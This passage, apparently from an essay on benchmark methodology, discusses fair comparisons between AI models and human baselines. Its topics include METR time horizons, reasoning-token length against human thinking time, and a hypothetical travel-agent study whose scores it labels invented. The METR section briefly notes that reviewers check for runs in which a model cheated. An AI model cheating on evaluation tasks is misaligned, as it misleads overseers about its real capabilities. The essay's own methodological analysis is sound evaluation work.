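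At least two experts attempted each task, and the better attempt became the human baseline. Taking the best attempt raises the baseline even if the experts are equally good. If individual scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the better of two independent attempts averages

$$\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx\mu+0.56\,\sigma$$

The better of two expert scores is a sensible baseline for testing whether a model can beat a good expert on a good day. But a model exactly as good as the experts will still average below that baseline, so the model should also be scored on the better of two attempts.

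Instructions can favour the model when researchers keep rewriting a prompt until the score improves. People usually get one version of the instructions, even if the first participants do badly. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by choosing the prompt using practice questions and not changing it afterwards. Researchers may also give hints unintentionally. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse was responding to small movements that questioners made when he reached the right number.

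Earlier exposure is harder to control, since nobody can undo a model's training on a question. New questions help, although a new question can still have a familiar form, as the altered riddles did. To keep the grading blind, someone can convert all the answers to one format before the graders see them. The graders can then guess which answers came from a model, and if they guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't blind.

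### How much studies report about their people

Most studies report too little about how they tested people for a reader to check these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score for it, but only one stated a time limit. In the other 48, a reader can't tell whether the people were rushing.

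*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' knowledge of chemistry and biology, says developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They should also describe what resources the people could use and how the human test differed from the AI's. If there was no human baseline, they should explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible.

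The number of people matters because a small sample gives a rough estimate. If a share $p$ of $n$ people answer a question correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 24 people each answer one question and 60% get it right, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere between 40% and 80%. A model that scores 70% has not clearly beaten them. Asking each person more questions helps less than it seems to, because answers from the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

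*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, while a person's results may get worse. People also can't set aside what they already know. For example, a driver looking for pedestrians uses what she has learned about streets.

Some comparisons have no real human baseline, only an idea of what any sensible person would do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. On the car-wash question, for example, models should be compared with the measured human accuracy of 71.5%, not with 100%, even though the right answer seems too obvious for anyone to miss.

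### Human time as a common scale

Matching every condition is expensive, and some tasks take days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. This measure is easy to understand, and it puts a five-minute fix and a two-day project on the same scale.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times:

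$$T=(t_1t_2\cdots t_n)^{1/n}$$

If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

Each model then attempts each task six times, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR calculates the model's time horizon from the results, using the same kind of logistic curve that Ward and colleagues later used for answers without written reasoning. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

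A time horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's finding that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On these largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

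Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like finding the crucial factor, the subject of Patel's complaint, than like fixing a program.

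### How far to trust the hours

The human times are uncertain, and the known errors bias them in different directions. Some tasks have long recorded times partly because the people who tried them happened to be slow, and a model that solves one of these tasks looks more capable than it is. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for such noise might shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

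METR's averages, on the other hand, leave out people who failed. If three people give up on a task and one finishes it in two hours, two hours probably underestimates the task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, changing 27 hours to 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

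The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%.

The time a task takes people also doesn't map evenly onto its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

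METR's people are also new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an experienced employee. In ordinary work, the alternative to using a model is that employee. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks delegated by its staff that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most on such work, far below 27 hours.

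Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim from the same kind of data. Extrapolating METR's trend using other benchmarks gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours as of September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. That ratio depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible or too badly described for anyone to complete, even a perfect agent would never get above 80%. Nobody knows how many tasks had these problems, so a fair comparison needs people to attempt a sample of the same tasks. Still, Naam is right that success on tidy tasks exaggerates what a model can do with untidy ones. METR's own tests on messier tasks found the same.

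### Minutes and tokens

A time horizon measures how many minutes a task takes people, but not the model's effort. If tokens of written reasoning corresponded to minutes of human thought, researchers could match effort directly.

Some evidence supports this. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with people's response times on seven kinds of task, from arithmetic to visual puzzles. MIT News described the result as a similar "cost of thinking" for models and people. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlations as 0.97 across kinds of task and an average of 0.57 across problems of the same kind. The first is very high but rests on seven data points. The second means that human response time accounts for about a third of the variation in the length of the model's reasoning ($0.57^2\approx0.32$), with both on logarithmic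 scales.

Part of such a match could come from question length, since longer questions take people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems about finding the best explanation. Question length correlated strongly with human time (0.67), but the link between human time and reasoning tokens remained after the study controlled for length, clearly so for GPT-OSS-120B. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that both people and models put more effort into harder decisions about which online posts to remove.

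However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general match between the tokens that reasoning models spent on an item and the time people took over it. Across three reasoning tasks, people's successful attempts at a given problem lasted longer than their failed ones, while models wrote more when they failed. People may give up when they can't see a way forward, whereas models often keep writing.

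Critics object that two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as a bird and a car may take similar times to make similar journeys. They also note that models sometimes write at length about 2 + 2, which looks more like habit than effort. Hu and Wang tested two open models at low, medium and high effort settings. The match with human times hardly changed, and they concluded that it comes from training. However, on several tasks the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote, and Hu and Wang had said that a stable match would be uninformative in that case.

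Their better evidence comes from arithmetic. Models wrote more for three numbers than for two, and more when a sum involved carrying. The difference was in the expected direction in 47 of 48 such comparisons, which a general habit of writing at length would not produce. They also cite work on models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, in which the average correlation with human time fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The imitators had learned to write long notes but had learned less well when to write them.

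The length of a model's reasoning is a fair guide to which kinds of task are harder, but no fixed number of tokens corresponds to a minute of human thinking. A study therefore can't equalize conditions by giving people ten minutes and a model "ten minutes' worth" of tokens.

### Each side at its best

One may object that conditions shouldn't be matched at all. A person without notes and a model without tools are both handicapped, and a traveller would want help from neither. He wants to know whether a chatbot or a travel agent, each working the way it works best, is more likely to get him across the border.

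That is the right comparison for his purposes, but it needs a limit, because "at its best" could mean a thousand attempts by the model or a year's work by a team of agents. He is limited by what he can pay and how long he can wait, so a study could give both sides the same budget and deadline and let them use the tools they like. If the model can make twenty attempts for the price of ten minutes of an agent's time, the study should count that as a real advantage.

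But many users don't get a model's best answer. They send one message and act on the first reply, which the model may have produced without reasoning because the request was classed as too simple to need it. A score from a carefully arranged test, in which the model reviews its answer and searches for entry rules, will overstate the quality of the advice these users receive.

A contest between the two at their best also doesn't show why one of them won. If the agent wins, the model may have been unable to combine the facts, run out of budget, or never looked up the rule. We need matched conditions to find out which. Conditions can be matched by giving one side something it lacked, as when Lampinen gave the models a little of the practice that people had already had.

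A good design can serve both purposes by testing people and models at more than one level of effort.

### The passport question as an experiment

A fair comparison could use 40 pairs of unpublished travel requests, built like the paired questions that Li and colleagues used. In each pair, one request contains a hidden conflict like the one with the passport, and the other has a small change that removes the conflict. Each request asks only for an itinerary.

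Forty experienced travel agents take part, paid by the hour with a bonus for good answers. Each sees only one version of every pair, so the second version can't give away the first. They answer 20 requests quickly, speaking for three minutes on each without notes while software transcribes the answer. They have an hour for each of the other 20, with notes, a search engine and time to revise. The two conditions use different requests so that an agent's quick answer can't influence her careful one, as it can in the two-response method.

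The model answers every request ten times, in a new conversation each time. In the hurried condition it writes no reasoning and has no tools. In the unhurried condition it can reason at length, search, and revise its draft. The model and the people get the same instructions and two practice requests. At the end, a quiz covers each entry rule separately.

Graders see all the answers in one format without knowing the source. They score them as follows:

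- **Breadth** is a count of fields, as for the original itinerary.
- **Depth** is Li and colleagues' selectivity: the share of answers that warn about the conflict where there is one, minus the share that give the same warning where there isn't.
- **Errors caught** comes from a separate step. Everyone gets their own first draft back, with the time or reasoning that belongs to the condition, and marks whatever is wrong. The score is the share of errors marked minus the share of correct statements marked.

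A fair test of depth must use requests that need about equally long chains of inference, or report scores separately by length. The models and people should also all check the same set of drafts by other writers, because a careful writer leaves fewer errors in their own draft, and those may be harder to find.

Suppose the results look like this (all the scores are invented):

| | Breadth | Depth | Errors caught |
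|---|---|---|---|
| Model, hurried | 9 fields | 35% | 15% |
| Model, unhurried | 11 fields | 80% | 60% |
| Agents, hurried | 3 fields | 45% | 20% |
| Agents, unhurried | 7 fields | 85% | 65% |

A study that compared the hurried model with the unhurried agents would find the agents 50 points ahead on depth and 50 points ahead on catching errors. It might conclude that the model knows a great deal but can't reason or check its work. Most of the gap comes from the conditions, however. For depth,

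$$85-35=(85-80)+(80-35)=5+45$$

One can split the 50-point gap between the hurried model and the unhurried agents in two ways. Giving the model more time raises its score by 45 points, which leaves it 5 points behind the unhurried agents. Alternatively, the hurried agents score 10 points higher than the hurried model, and more time raises the agents' score by another 40.

The same lopsided comparison also understates the model's lead in breadth. The hurried model covers two more fields than the unhurried agents, but it leads by six when both are hurried and by four when neither is. Combining the scores into a single total would hide these differences.

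The mistake can just as easily favor the model. Comparing the unhurried model with the hurried agents would put the model 35 points ahead on depth, and a study that paid crowd workers by the question could unintentionally produce a similar result.

Each version gets 400 answers from each side in each condition. Even if all these answers were independent, chance could shift the difference in depth in the unhurried condition by five or six points either way, so the agents' 5-point lead would not be convincing. Even this inconclusive result would take 840 hours of the agents' work, which helps explain why so few studies give people enough time.

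The design would show a real difference if there were one. If the unhurried model had scored 50% on depth instead of 80%, the agents would still be 35 points ahead even though both had time and tools. If the model had also answered the quiz questions about entry rules correctly, that would rule out ignorance, and the most likely remaining explanation would be that it doesn't think to apply a rule nobody has mentioned.
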